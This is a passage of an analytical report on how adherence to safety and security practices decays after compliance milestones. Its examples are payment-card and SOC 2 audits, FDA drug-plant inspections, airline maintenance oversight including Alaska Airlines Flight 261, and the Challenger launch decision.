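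A fair test would take companies that have not yet been breached, record which are compliant, and compare theft rates over the following year between compliant and noncompliant companies of similar size, business and security budget. Verizon's claim covers only companies that suffered a breach, so neither rate can be calculated from it. Many of the individual controls probably do help, since a patch closes a known hole, but the breach investigations do not show how much protection a company loses when it slips from full compliance to 95%.

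### SOC 2, ISO 27001 and CMMI

Companies that sell software to other businesses often have to produce a SOC 2 report before a customer will sign. For this report, an accounting firm examines the company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, other areas such as privacy or availability. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the rules. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers how well they worked over a period, commonly three months to a year.

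A company might have a rule to close an employee's accounts within a day of departure. For a Type 1 report, the auditor checks that the company has a suitable procedure in place. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also takes a sample of people who left during the period and compares their last working days with the dates their accounts closed. If staff stopped following the rule halfway through the period, the auditor has a good chance of noticing, whereas a Type 1 report cannot expose such decay. Neither type covers the months that follow, when customers may still be relying on the report. The company also writes the description of its own controls and can leave one out the next year, which a customer would notice only by comparing the two reports.

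ISO 27001 certification involves yearly surveillance audits, so a company that abandons its certified practices after the first audit risks being caught within about a year. However, an auditor on a short visit will look at only part of the system.

Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI) has less oversight between milestones. It grew out of work at Carnegie Mellon University on judging software suppliers, and it rates an organisation's processes on five levels, from improvised work to continual, measured improvement. A rating from a full appraisal lasts three years, with no compulsory annual check. An organisation can advertise its level throughout that period, even if the teams that earned it have broken up. Verizon, which recommends maturity models to its clients, warns that they can lead staff to celebrate reaching a level and lose sight of results.

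A researcher could measure decay after one of these milestones by comparing the share of code changes that a second engineer reviewed in the month of the appraisal with the share a year later. Research on security certificates has mostly used other methods. In *Making Sense of Certification Internalization*, Danylak, Lins and colleagues (2022) reviewed 60 articles on how organisations absorb certified practices into daily work, and found that the articles were overwhelmingly about general management certificates such as ISO 9001 and the environmental standard ISO 14001. They therefore interviewed 16 people at technology providers and certification bodies, and concluded that maintenance after the audit is critical to making the practices last.

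The interviews also show how little a certificate may change. One provider needed a record of how it processed personal data but had no tool for keeping one, and its certification team decided that knowing where to find the information was enough. Another provider, which could hold the same kind of certificate, compared its habits with the criteria and began to check employees' access rights in a more automated way. Interviews cannot measure the rate of decay, which remains much less certain for software certificates than for card security.

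Some assurance reports may rest on no real testing. In March 2026 an anonymous group alleged that Delve, a start-up that sells compliance software, produced fake evidence and wrote auditors' conclusions for firms that approved them without proper checks (DeepDelver, *Delve*, 2026). According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the group consists of former customers and also alleged that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical. Delve's founders denied the accusations and called them a "coordinated smear campaign", the student newspaper The Tech (2026) reported. Delve also promised to remove substandard audit firms from its network and offered customers free repeat audits, according to a summary by Observatorio Global UDLAP, a university news service.

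The allegations remain disputed, and Delve's offer of new audits is not an admission that it fabricated the old ones. Similar wording across reports would not prove fabrication either, because auditors routinely work from templates. Identical test results for companies with different systems, or a lack of any working papers behind the reports, would be much stronger evidence. If the allegations are true, poor security later found at a customer would not show that its practices had decayed, because nobody had established that those practices existed when the auditor signed.

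Audit firms in the AICPA's peer review programme must have another firm review their work once every three years, according to the AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025). Practices can decay after this compliance milestone too. A firm that began to cut corners soon after its review could issue unreliable reports for most of three years before the next review.

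## Drug manufacturing between inspections

The FDA's inspection records cover the same drug plants over many years, whereas Verizon's samples of companies change. Each inspection has a result, ranging from "no action indicated" to "official action indicated". *Decay, Shock, and Renewal* (Anand, Gray and Siemsen, 2012) used these records to track plants around the world from one inspection to the next.

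### The same plants over time

Anand and his co-authors studied operational routines, the steps that staff repeat to keep a medicine the same from batch to batch, such as cleaning a mixing tank between products. They used the FDA's findings to measure how well staff followed these routines, and looked at how the findings changed with the time since the previous inspection. Adherence tended to fall as time passed, across much of the industry. Inspections halted the decline, which is why the researchers call them renewals.

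They entered time into their model as a natural logarithm, so every doubling of the interval has the same estimated effect. If β is the effect of one unit of log time, going from one year to two changes the result by β × ln 2, or 0.69β, and going from two years to four changes it by the same amount. Most of the slippage in the model therefore comes early, but this pattern results from the choice of a logarithm and is not a finding.

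In the Medical Industry Leadership Institute's *Better, But for How Long?* (2014), Siemsen advised the FDA that the longer a plant has gone without an inspection, the more likely it is to need one. This helps the agency decide which of two similar plants to visit first. To choose between a two-year and a four-year cycle, the agency would also need to know how large this effect is in practical terms, such as how many more plants in a hundred would fail after the longer wait.

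Decay varied significantly between plants. Richard Manning, a consultant who commented on the study in the same publication, noted that firms with several sites had less decay than single-site firms. He added that the data allowed no comparisons beyond the United States and Europe, even though production was growing fast in Asia. Nor, he wrote, did the data show whether thin margins lead to more decay among generic manufacturers.

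Management may explain part of the variation. According to the trade magazine Pharma Manufacturing, senior managers at the plants with the best records insisted on the routines even under serious cost or delivery pressure, and ran their own internal checks. At one maker of over-the-counter medicines, managers scolded quality staff for bringing bad news and kept the lines running whatever the consequences. Cause and effect are hard to separate in such accounts, because a manager whose plant keeps passing inspections can easily seem committed.

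Adherence declined after mergers, whereas acquisitions halted decay much as inspections did. In the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Tendency of operational routines to falter is widespread but fixable*, Anand attributed the decline to distraction, as managers compete for control, staff fear for their jobs and the new company combines or drops product lines. In an acquisition, a healthier and larger company usually buys a weaker one and may bring better quality control.

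Some of the apparent renewal after acquisitions could be regression to the mean, because companies do not choose plants to buy at random. If a plant comes up for sale after an unusually bad inspection, its next result will probably be better under any owner, because part of the bad result was bad luck. A fairer test would compare acquired plants with plants that had equally poor results but did not change owners.

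*Organization Science*, which published the study, later corrected the sign of one coefficient, from −0.037 to 0.037 (*Erratum*, 2020). The coefficient is for the product of log time and a variable labelled "POutcomeVA", which evidently marks plants whose previous inspection ended in "voluntary action indicated". In a model of this kind, the effect of time is β for the comparison plants and β + 0.037 for the marked plants. The correction does not change β, so the main finding about time stands.

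The correction changes the comparison between plants with different histories. Over an interval that grows from one year to four, it moves the estimate for the marked plants by 2 × 0.037 × ln 4, or about 0.10 on the model's scale. If higher values stand for worse inspections, these plants deteriorated faster than the comparison plants, not more slowly as the original estimate implied. That would make sense if companies let improvements lapse when the FDA has only suggested them.

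### What the inspection records leave out

These records show adherence only on the days when an inspector is in the plant. A plant that did well at one visit and badly four years later may have slipped gradually, or it may have lost its head of quality shortly before the second visit. Nobody measured adherence in the weeks after an inspection, so the claim that inspections renew it is inferred from better results at plants with a recent visit. Those results may also be better because an inspector who returns after a few months looks mainly at whether staff have corrected the faults on the last list, and so finds less.

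The FDA's choice of plants can bias the estimate in either direction. Until 2012, the law required the FDA to inspect domestic drug plants every two years but set no interval for foreign ones, according to the FDA's *Compliance Program 7356.002* (2017). The FDA acknowledged in 2004 that it could no longer keep to this schedule because the number of registered plants had grown by more than 400% in 25 years, so it had to choose which plants to inspect. The economist Jeffrey Macher found that plants with an official-action result were 13% more likely to be inspected, as Pharma Manufacturing reported. If the FDA waits longest to inspect the best plants, long intervals belong mostly to good plants, and the true decay is larger than the estimate.

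Some inspections have the opposite effect and make decay look faster than it is. *Drug Safety* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes "for-cause" inspections, which follow a complaint, a report of a faulty product or some other sign of trouble. When a complaint prompts an inspection after a long gap, the problem behind the complaint accounts for both the timing of the inspection and the bad result.

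Inspectors also differ in how many violations they detect. Macher found that inspectors were 7% more likely to detect violations after completing the FDA's basic drug course than before it, and that those who had done few drug inspections in the past year detected fewer. His work with Nickerson drew on more than 14,000 inspections of roughly 3,700 facilities over 14 years, an average of one visit per facility every 3.7 years. With so few visits to each plant, it is easy to mistake a difference between inspectors for a change in the plant's compliance.

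The standard can also rise between visits, because the FDA enforces "current good manufacturing practice". But other features of the system would hide decay. Foreign plants have usually had weeks of notice, and the agency tends to return sooner to weak plants. Anand and colleagues still found decay, so the direction of their result is fairly convincing, but the rate is much less certain.

### Recalls and shortages after an inspection

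An inspection result is a useful measure of adherence only if it is related to what the plant later produces. Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, tested this at plants that make medical devices, which the FDA also inspects. They linked 4,767 inspections between 2000 and 2006 to 2,863 recalls, using a Cox model, which estimates how much each factor multiplies the risk of a recall at any given moment.

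The inspection results did predict recalls. In a version of the model that leaves out how often the investigator had been to the plant before, the coefficient for "no action indicated" is −0.41 relative to "official action indicated". Since e^−0.41 is about 0.66, plants with the best result had about a third less recall risk than those with the worst.

Inspection results became unreliable predictors of medical device recalls as investigators got to know a plant. Compared with an investigator's first visit, the risk of a recall was 21% higher after the second and 57% higher after the third, regardless of the inspection result. Ball suggested that complacency was the reason in Outsourcing-Pharma's *Rotating FDA inspections at manufacturers to reduce medical device recall rate* (2017), and the researchers recommended rotating investigators between plants.

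The online appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* gives some reason to doubt that the risk rose because the FDA sends the same investigator back to plants it already knows are in trouble. A plant's previous result did not predict how often an investigator had been there. The risk also rose only when the same investigator made consecutive visits, as happened in 73% of repeat visits. It was lower when a colleague had inspected the plant in between. If the FDA were sending investigators back to troubled plants, the risk should have been higher in both cases. The figure for third visits is less certain than the one for second visits, because there were only 171 third visits, compared with 1,285 second visits.

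The finding concerns medical devices rather than drugs, and a recall also depends on whether the company notices a fault and admits it. It still matters for any attempt to measure decay from inspection records, because inspections can also become less thorough. When they do, a plant whose practices are getting worse will appear stable.

Research on drug plants has studied shortages as the outcome. GAO reported in 2016 that plants with the FDA's worst inspection result tended to develop shortages soon afterwards, which raised concern that compulsory repairs were interrupting supply. However, a badly run plant is more likely both to fail an inspection and to run short of drugs, so shortages can follow failed inspections even if the inspections do no harm.

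Wang, Ball and colleagues (2025), in *Obligatory Responses to FDA Inspection Outcomes and Future Drug Shortages*, used instrumental variables to try to separate the effect of an inspection result from the effect of the plant's condition. This method needs a factor that changes the inspection result but is otherwise unrelated to shortages. In principle, the inspector's strictness could serve if inspectors are assigned by chance, because a strict inspector gives worse results without making the plant any worse. The researchers found that official-action results reduced the risk of later shortages. According to Koon, shortages in the following 12 months were 77.2% less likely after a voluntary-action result and 96.4% less likely after an official-action one.

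The second figure, a 96.4% reduction, seems too high. An FDA task force attributed 62% of the shortages between 2013 and 2017 to quality problems, so fixing every quality problem at a typical plant would prevent only about that share of its shortages. A 96.4% reduction would require plants whose shortages came almost entirely from poor quality. That may be true of plants that receive an official-action result, but the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

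The pattern supports the idea that inspections act as renewals, with a stronger effect when the plant has to respond, but it covers only a year. If the repairs decay, as Anand and colleagues' findings suggest they would, part of the benefit may be gone before the next inspection.

### The pandemic gap

In March 2020 the FDA stopped most of its inspections because of COVID-19. The pause lengthened the time between inspections for thousands of plants at once, regardless of how well each was run. Emily Cuddy, an economist at Duke University, and two colleagues analysed the FDA's drug inspections from 2012 to 2022. Myshko (2023), in *FDA Site Inspections Decreased During Pandemic. Questions Continue about Drug Quality*, gives their counts for 2012 and 2019. The table's 2022 figures are calculated from the declines Cuddy and her colleagues reported, 79% abroad and 35% in the US, and its fiscal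 2023 figures come from GAO.

| Year | Foreign inspections | Domestic inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 648 | 1,392 |
| 2019 | 954 | 738 |
| 2022 | about 200 | about 480 |
| Fiscal 2023 (October 2022 to September 2023) | 621 | 444 |

Between April 2020 and March 2021, the FDA inspected no plants in China or India. Travel restrictions do not explain the whole delay, because Mexico reopened to travellers in 2020 but the FDA did not inspect a drug plant there until 2022, according to *Professors Say the FDA Should Resume Rate of Inspections*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business. In the same piece, David Ridley, one of Cuddy's co-authors, warned that generic manufacturers have a reason to cut quality when nobody is checking.

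In 2019, 14% of domestic and 9% of foreign FDA inspections ended in official action. Both shares had doubled by 2021, according to *FDA's lack of onsite inspections may have compromised drug quality, study says* (Eglovitch, 2023). A decay in safety practices would produce such a rise, but so would a change in which plants the FDA visited. About 70% of inspections during the pandemic were return visits to plants with earlier deficiencies, and the plants the FDA inspected were nearly twice as likely to have a poor record as those it did not. Cuddy and her colleagues themselves say the choice of sites may explain the increase.

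The choice of sites could account for all of the rise or for less than half of it, depending on how often the FDA visited plants with a poor record before the pandemic. Suppose that inspections of these plants are three times as likely as others to end in official action, and that their share of all inspections rose from 35% to 70%. The overall rate of official action would rise by about 40% even if nothing changed at any plant. If their share rose from 20% to 70% and they were five times as likely to end in official action, the rate would slightly more than double.

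Inspections also became more thorough. Inspectors spent five to eight days on each before 2020 and seven to 15 days by 2022, according to Myshko. Longer visits tend to find more faults. During the pandemic, however, the FDA began giving advance notice to American plants as well as foreign ones, which should have led inspectors to find fewer.

The timing also counts against decay as the main cause. In fiscal 2019 the FDA made about 1,700 inspections among 4,200 plants, or an average of one per plant every two and a half years. By 2021 the pause in inspections had added perhaps a year to that interval. When decay is modeled on the logarithm of time, going from 2.5 years to 3.5 has only about half the effect of going from one year to two. A small loss of adherence could double the failure rate only if many plants had been just above the passing standard.

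Later figures support the same conclusion. The FDA said that only 6% of the sites it inspected in 2023 had serious problems (Fortune, 2024), compared with about 11% in 2019 for foreign and domestic inspections together. The comparison is approximate because the FDA may count "serious problems" differently from official action. Still, if practices had decayed badly across the industry during the pause, the first full year of broader inspections should have found more problems than usual. Most of the rise in 2021 most likely came from inspecting riskier plants, with decay adding a smaller amount that these figures cannot isolate.

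To isolate the effect of the time between inspections, the FDA could compare plants that had the same record in 2019 and the same kind of inspection afterwards, but different intervals in between. Choosing some of the overdue plants for inspection at random would be better still.

### Too few inspectors

The shortfall in inspections outlasted the travel restrictions. According to GAO, the FDA had largely resumed visits by March 2022, but its total for fiscal 2023 was still 36% below that of fiscal 2019. Foreign inspections had returned much of the way to their 2019 level, while domestic ones remained about 40% below theirs. DCAT Value Chain Insights' *A Shortage of Inspectors Curtailing FDA Inspections* noted that FDA officials blamed a lack of investigators and expected totals for fiscal 2024 to stay below the 2019 level.

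GAO found that since November 2021, investigators had generally left the FDA faster than it could hire them. Many of those who remained had little experience. The FDA attributed the departures to pay, frequent and difficult travel, heavy workloads, poor training and the strain on life outside work. It had begun to address pay and training but had no full plan for travel or workload, partly because lighter schedules would mean fewer inspections. GAO recommended that the FDA develop such a plan, and the Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the agency, agreed.

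A new investigator has not grown complacent through familiarity with a plant, but may miss faults that a well-trained colleague would see. Rotating investigators, which Cuddy and her colleagues also recommend, works only if the agency has enough trained people.

In 2024 the Associated Press counted about 2,000 plants that the FDA had not inspected since before the pandemic, out of a little over 4,000 in the agency's catalogue. The count excluded plants that had registered since the pandemic began and were still waiting for a first inspection. It also disregarded visits for new drug approvals. European regulators may have inspected some of the overdue plants. Since 2020 the FDA has accepted their reports on plants outside Europe, including in China and India, and their inspections could renew a plant's routines as well as the FDA's could.

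At its fiscal 2023 pace, the FDA would need almost four years to inspect every plant once, even if it made no repeat visits in that time. It gives priority to the plants it considers riskiest, based partly on their compliance history and whether anyone has inspected them in the last four years. This is a sensible use of scarce staff, but plants with good records go the longest without inspection, and those records become less informative each year.

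Stretched oversight may also be associated with worse inspection results in food production, which the FDA inspects partly through state agencies. Tchuente (2026), in *Scale and Capacity Limits in Decentralized FDA Food-Safety Enforcement*, compared American counties from 2009 to 2019 to find the number of food businesses at which the pattern of results changed. In counties with more than 71 food businesses, inspections per business grew more slowly or fell as the number of businesses increased, while the share of inspections ending in official action rose more steeply. Each doubling in the number of businesses added about 0.7 percentage points more to that share than it did in counties with fewer businesses. The share averaged 4%.

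Tchuente also describes a jump in serious findings at the threshold, but the estimate is 0.6 percentage points with a standard error of 6.7, so it provides no real evidence of a sudden break. The evidence for the steeper slope is much stronger. The slope could mean that businesses take less care where inspectors are stretched, or that large counties contain riskier kinds of food production. Tchuente treats the threshold as a description of the pattern, not a cause of it. To find out whether thin coverage itself lowers adherence, the FDA would have to vary how often it inspects similar businesses and then examine them all in the same way.

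## Aircraft maintenance after approval

Airlines must by law continuously monitor their own maintenance, whereas FDA inspectors may go years without inspecting a drug plant. Safety depends heavily on how well airlines do this monitoring and on whether mechanics do the work they sign for.

### How an approved programme is meant to stay sound

For each type of aircraft, an FAA-chaired committee of manufacturers and airlines lists the minimum maintenance tasks and the longest interval allowed for each. The manufacturer turns the list into a planning document and model task cards. Each airline uses these to build its own programme, subject to FAA approval, and groups the tasks into packages. In the late 1990s, Alaska Airlines carried out a light "A check" every 250 flight hours and a heavy "C check", which kept the aircraft in the hangar for several days, every 15 months.

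Mechanics work from a task card that lists the steps, and sign it when they finish. For some critical tasks, an inspector must sign too. A mechanic who finds a fault opens another card to record the fault and the planned repair.

Federal rules also require a system of "continuing analysis and surveillance". The airline collects pilots' reports, delays, unplanned part removals and audit results, looks for signs that the programme is failing, and corrects it. The airline may also use these data to argue for doing a task less often. A principal maintenance inspector at the FAA oversees the programme and approves the more important changes. This system depends on accurate signatures. If a mechanic signs for a job done badly, the airline and the FAA both start from a false record.

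### Written procedures and actual work

Technicians often depart from the manual. McDonald, Corrigan and colleagues (2000), in *Safety management systems and safety culture in aircraft maintenance organisations*, studied four companies working under European rules. They read each company's official account of its procedures, interviewed 33 managers and surveyed the attitudes of 622 staff. In a separate questionnaire, they asked technicians who had just finished a task whether they had consulted the manual, whether they had followed it and, if not, why. In 34% of the 286 completed questionnaires, the technician reported not following the official procedure.

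Asking technicians straight after the job reduces memory errors, but some may have hidden a shortcut, so the true share could be higher. The figure also counts harmless departures together with dangerous ones. It ranged from 30% to 47% across companies, but the difference was not statistically significant. If the questionnaires were split evenly, each company would have only about 70, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way, so the survey could easily have missed real differences.

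The FAA's medical institute later reviewed more than 200 works on failure to follow maintenance procedures. *Procedural Noncompliance in Aviation Maintenance* (Key, Schroeder and colleagues, 2022) reports that such failures contribute to between 40.5% and 87% of maintenance-related safety events. The range is wide because the underlying studies used different databases, aircraft and years. Key and her colleagues also say the rate has stayed steady for two decades.

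Estimating the risk of departing from the manual requires knowing how often technicians do so when nothing goes wrong. If they depart from it on 34% of all tasks, as in the European survey, and 40.5% of events involve a departure, then a task done outside the procedure is about 1.3 times as likely to lead to an event as one done by the manual. If 87% of events involve one, it is about 13 times as likely. The evidence is therefore consistent with anything from a slightly higher risk to a much higher one.

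Many technicians would reply that the manual itself is faulty or impractical, and some evidence supports them. In the European survey, those who had consulted the manual but not followed it were more likely to say that the task card or the necessary steps were unclear. Managers expected technicians to follow every procedure exactly, yet often admitted that this would hugely delay production if everyone did it. Key and colleagues describe a 2011 helicopter crash near Las Vegas that killed five people. Maintenance staff had not followed the rules on reusing a self-locking nut, and had fitted a safety pin badly or left it out. Investigators also blamed fatigue, work schedules and a lack of detail in the written instructions.

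But a bad manual does not justify every departure from it. The most common reasons in the European survey were that there was an easier way (45%) or a quicker way (43%). Either could be a real improvement or a skipped step. US rules already let mechanics use methods other than the manufacturer's if the FAA accepts them. An unofficial shortcut gets no such review, and the technician who invents it may not know why an engineer included the step it skips.

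Decay is also harder to detect when a procedure is unworkable, because technicians may have stopped following it or may never have followed it. Each questionnaire covered one task on one day, so the survey cannot distinguish between these cases.

### Why audits of documents miss the gap

Technicians sign the same card whether they complete every step or take a shortcut, so an auditor who reads only the cards will not detect the shortcut. In two of the companies that McDonald and colleagues studied, auditors checked documents and facilities but did not watch anyone work. A third company also examined one zone of an aircraft each week, which could reveal poor workmanship.

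Only Company C had auditors who followed a job from start to finish and sometimes watched it. Even there, 37% of technicians reported departing from the procedure. Because the samples were small, this is only weak evidence that watching is ineffective. Auditors can watch only a few jobs, and technicians may keep to the manual while being watched. Staff at the four companies also rated their employer's commitment to safety differently, but there was no matching difference in how often technicians departed from the manual. McDonald and colleagues suggest that technicians share a professional culture across companies, in which they feel responsible for the aircraft's safety and treat the manual as an aid to their own judgment.

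### Alaska Airlines Flight 261

On 31 January 2000, an Alaska Airlines MD-83 crashed into the Pacific off California, killing all 88 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the crash to a nut in the tail. A motor turns a long screw inside this nut to tilt the horizontal stabiliser, the small rear wing that helps control whether the nose points up or down. The nut's threads had worn so thin that they sheared off, and the pilots lost control.

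Two maintenance tasks should have prevented this. Mechanics had to grease the screw and nut and, less often, measure the looseness between them, known as end play, to see how far the threads had worn. The airline's records showed a lubrication on 24 September 1999, four months before the crash. Yet the NTSB's *Loss of Control and Impact with Pacific Ocean, Alaska Airlines Flight 261* (2003) reported no effective grease where the screw and nut met. The mechanic responsible for that lubrication thought the job took about an hour, whereas Boeing, which had taken over the manufacturer, estimated about four and a half hours of work. The investigators concluded that mechanics had missed or inadequately performed this lubrication and at least one before it.

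An auditor checking the file would have found the task recorded as complete and on time. The procedure was awkward, because mechanics reached the screw through two small openings, the larger eight inches by seven, and worked largely by feel once a hand inside blocked the view. No second person had to inspect the result.

Meanwhile, Alaska Airlines had been doing both tasks less often. Its programme began in 1985 with lubrication every 700 flight hours, and the airline shortened the interval to 500 hours in 1987. Every later change before the crash lengthened the interval.

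| Date | Task | Interval before (flight hours) | Interval after (flight hours) | What is known of the approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1988 | Lubrication | 500 | 1,000 | NTSB did not determine what justification the airline gave, if any |
| By July 1988 | End play check | 5,000 | about 6,400 | Needed FAA approval; no information on the justification |
| February 1991 | Lubrication | 1,000 | 1,200 | Justification not determined |
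| December 1994 | Lubrication | 1,200 | 1,600 | Justification not determined |
| April 1996 | End play check | about 6,400 | about 9,550 | FAA approved it in advance, on data from five aircraft |
| July 1996 | Lubrication | 1,600 | about 2,550 | FAA inspector accepted it, citing the manufacturer's new interval of 3,600 |

The figures are approximate because Alaska Airlines set the intervals in months. In April 1996 it lengthened the interval between end play checks from 26 months to 30, an increase of 15%. But the aircraft were now flying about 318 hours a month instead of 246, so the interval in flight hours grew by almost half. Threads wear with use, and the manufacturer had recommended a check every 30 months or every 7,000 to 7,200 flight hours, whichever came first. The airline used the 30-month limit but set no limit in hours.

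Nobody had examined the end play check or the lubrication task closely before the 1996 extensions. The airline asked the FAA to extend the whole C check, and neither considered the end play check separately. For lubrication, the FAA's inspector relied on the manufacturer's new interval. The committee responsible for that interval had not considered the earlier recommendation of 600 to 900 hours, and Boeing's design engineers didn't know about the change. The NTSB also objected to treating a lack of reported faults as a reason to check less often. Mechanics who measure a part every two years or so will report few problems, even if it is wearing badly.

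In September 1997, a mechanic and an inspector measured the aircraft's end play at 0.040 inches, exactly the permitted maximum, and planned to replace the nut. Three days later, colleagues measured it again, got 0.033 inches, and returned the aircraft to service. It flew nearly 9,000 more hours before the crash. Its next check was due in March 2000, but under the manufacturer's limit it would have been due at least 1,800 flight hours before the crash.

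Poor lubrication damaged the nut, and the longer inspection interval removed a chance to find the damage. Normal wear, about 0.001 inches per 1,000 flight hours, would not have destroyed the nut over that interval. It would have taken even the higher 1997 reading only to about 0.049 inches, and the threads begin to give way at about 0.093. In laboratory tests, metal without grease wore about ten times as fast as metal with it. Extending the lubrication interval also made each missed lubrication more serious. One miss leaves 1,000 hours between greasings on a 500-hour cycle and 5,100 on a 2,550-hour cycle.

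A newspaper comparison from the month after the crash also suggests that the lubrication interval was not the whole explanation. US Airways lubricated its jackscrews as rarely as Alaska Airlines did, but emergency inspections found no reportable problems on its 62 aircraft of this type and six on Alaska's 34, according to The Seattle Times' *Many airlines lubricated jackscrews more often than Alaska* (2000). If the six problems had fallen at random among the 96 aircraft, the chance of all six being at Alaska would be about one in 700. Differences in how well mechanics did the work are a likely explanation, though the fleets may have differed in other ways.

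### When the regulator approves a weaker rule

Alaska Airlines' extensions changed the requirement, so they were not decay. A mechanic who greased the screw properly every 2,550 hours was complying fully, though this was about a fifth as often as in 1987. Counting every extension as decay would include even those backed by good evidence that the task was unnecessary. But measuring only adherence would make the 1999 programme look as careful as the 1987 one. It is better to record changes to a rule separately from adherence to it, and to ask whether anyone tested each change. The NTSB concluded that the airline lacked adequate technical data for the end play extension.

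Even with the FAA's approval, the changes were hard to challenge. Passengers had no practical way to see them, and each step looked modest compared with the previous one, a pattern that theories of gradual drift try to explain. Under a reliability programme that the FAA authorised in 1995, the airline could lengthen some intervals by any amount, up to the manufacturer's recommendation, without asking the FAA.

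The missed lubrication broke a rule that still applied, but it may not have resulted from a decay in the airline's safety practices. Three of its 34 aircraft of this type had abnormally fast wear, and the same San Francisco mechanic had greased at least two of them. Poor technique by one mechanic could explain the wear just as well as a general decline in maintenance could.

In April 2000, an FAA team found that the airline's staff were not following company procedures, that the maintenance manual did not match the work done in the hangars, and that mechanics were changing work cards without approval. The airline's supposedly continuous surveillance relied on audits every 12 or 24 months. An FAA inspection in 1995 had listed 16 violations. The findings in 2000 were more serious, which may reflect a decline since 1995 or a larger team inspecting more closely after a fatal crash.

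The FAA had also been watching less closely. In October 1998 it moved Alaska Airlines to a new oversight system, which took up inspectors' time with training and paperwork. "Nobody was out there looking at the carrier," the FAA's former principal inspector for the airline told investigators. In November 1999, the head of the local FAA office asked for more staff and warned of a higher risk of accidents at the airline.

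After the crash, Alaska Airlines promised extensive changes to its maintenance programme, and in July 2001 an FAA panel declared the failings corrected. The panel relied mainly on presentations by the airline. A year later, Alaska Airlines reported finding badly worn rudder bearings with little or no grease, and the NTSB doubted that the changes had been thorough enough.

### Missed inspections at Southwest Airlines

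After part of an Aloha Airlines 737's fuselage tore off in flight in 1988, the FAA ordered airlines to inspect certain older 737s for cracks every 4,500 flights once the aircraft had made 35,000. The requirement stayed the same for Southwest, but on 14 March 2007 the airline discovered that it had missed these inspections on 46 aircraft. It told the FAA's principal maintenance inspector the next day.

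FAA rules required Southwest to ground the aircraft. According to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Review of FAA’s Safety Oversight of Airlines and Use of Regulatory Partnership* (2008), the inspector instead encouraged the airline to use a voluntary disclosure programme that would spare it a penalty. Southwest flew the aircraft another 1,451 times over eight days. In total, it had flown aircraft in breach of the order for up to nine months. When it inspected them, it found cracks in five.

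The inspector was too close to the airline. The Southwest manager who handled these disclosures had worked under the inspector at the FAA and had moved from the agency to the airline in two weeks. The inspector could also accept and close a disclosure without a second review. Southwest broke four safety orders eight times between December 2006 and the middle of 2008, while the FAA kept accepting its proposed remedies. Two other FAA inspectors reported what had happened. The agency removed one of them from oversight for five months after an unsubstantiated anonymous complaint.

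Southwest found the missed inspections itself, so its internal checks worked to some extent, though late. It is much less clear whether its practices had decayed. The FAA had not reviewed the airline's system for complying with safety orders since 1999, and 21 key inspections of the airline had been overdue, or not done, for at least five years. Southwest may have complied well in 1999 and slipped later, or its system may have been weak throughout.

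The DOT Office of Inspector General recommended rotating supervisory inspectors between airlines, much as Ball and colleagues later recommended for medical device plants. The FAA disagreed. More than a decade later, an agency investigation found that the same FAA office had accepted unsuitable cases into the disclosure programme, including two accidents from 2019. The office had also let Southwest fly 88 aircraft even though it knew the required inspections had not met the rules.

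### Too few inspectors in 2026

The FAA still has trouble monitoring airline maintenance. In a report dated 18 February 2026, the Inspector General concluded that the agency's staffing, workforce planning and travel budget were insufficient to oversee safety risks at United Airlines, according to Bloomberg Government's *FAA Resources ‘Insufficient’ to Oversee United Safety Risks* (2026). AVweb's *Audit Finds FAA Oversight Gaps At United* adds that a third of the posts were vacant and that some inspectors did not know they could request certain safety records from the airline. Shepardson reported for Reuters that the FAA sometimes inspected virtually instead of postponing a visit because it lacked staff.

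Inspectors can check many documents remotely, but they would have had little chance of noticing dry threads behind a small panel in an aircraft's tail that way. But the audit concerns the FAA's oversight and does not show that United's maintenance got worse.

The DOT Office of Inspector General found that FAA inspectors did not always identify recurring violations at another airline, SkyWest. Missing them makes decay harder to detect, because a fault that returns after a repair is one of the clearest signs that a practice has worsened. The FAA also left one problem with SkyWest's maintenance unresolved for more than four years.

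### Measuring adherence over time

The aviation evidence comes mostly from surveys and investigations of single airlines, and its main limit is that it includes little data on adherence by time since approval. The European survey has no earlier or later round, and accident investigators study airlines where something has already gone wrong. The steady share of events that Key and colleagues report gives no sign of a decline across the industry, but it is weak evidence about adherence because the share would stay the same if departures from procedure and all other causes of events doubled together.

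Researchers tracking adherence after approval would have to check the aircraft as well as the signed task cards. After Flight 261, the NTSB recommended that airlines permanently record each aircraft's end play and calculate how fast its threads were wearing. Unusually fast wear can reveal poor lubrication even when every task card is signed. But a single reading can be off by up to 0.030 inches, as much as normal wear would produce in 30,000 flight hours. To tell whether lubrication was getting worse, researchers would need to average readings over large fleets and use the same tools and methods throughout.

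## Why practices slip and which organisations slip most

The Alaska Airlines mechanic who badly underestimated how long a lubrication took could have made that mistake for several reasons. Perhaps nobody had discussed the task since training, or years of quick greasing had passed without trouble. The hangar may have been short of time, or managers may have preferred cheap work to careful work. Each cause would produce a different pattern of decay and call for a different remedy.

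### Fading attention

Before an audit, an organisation has a deadline, a project team and managers who ask about progress. Afterwards, the team returns to other work and managers stop asking. Adherence can then fall even if nobody means to cut corners and the workload stays the same. If this is the cause, adherence should fall soon after the milestone, mainly on tasks that someone has to remember. Payment-card security fits this pattern, since companies missed quarterly scans far more often than they let encryption lapse.

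Danylak and colleagues describe two kinds of work that a certification team has to continue after a security audit. The team passes corrections from the audit report to other staff, and it reconciles changes those staff make, such as adding product features or simplifying a process, with the certified practice. If the team breaks up, both kinds of work stop, and the organisation can move away from its certified practices simply by continuing to develop its products.

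One way to test this explanation is to send staff a reminder that carries no threat of a penalty. If adherence recovers, they had probably forgotten the task. If it doesn't, they may lack the time to do it or see no reason to.

### Harmless deviations that become normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how NASA came to launch the space shuttle Challenger with a flaw its engineers knew about. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and hot gas was not supposed to damage them. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one. The shuttle had returned safely, and they concluded that the ring still had a margin of safety. They came to treat some erosion as an acceptable risk, and judged later damage against that looser standard. On a cold morning in January 1986, a joint failed on Challenger and seven people died. In *The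 Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance.

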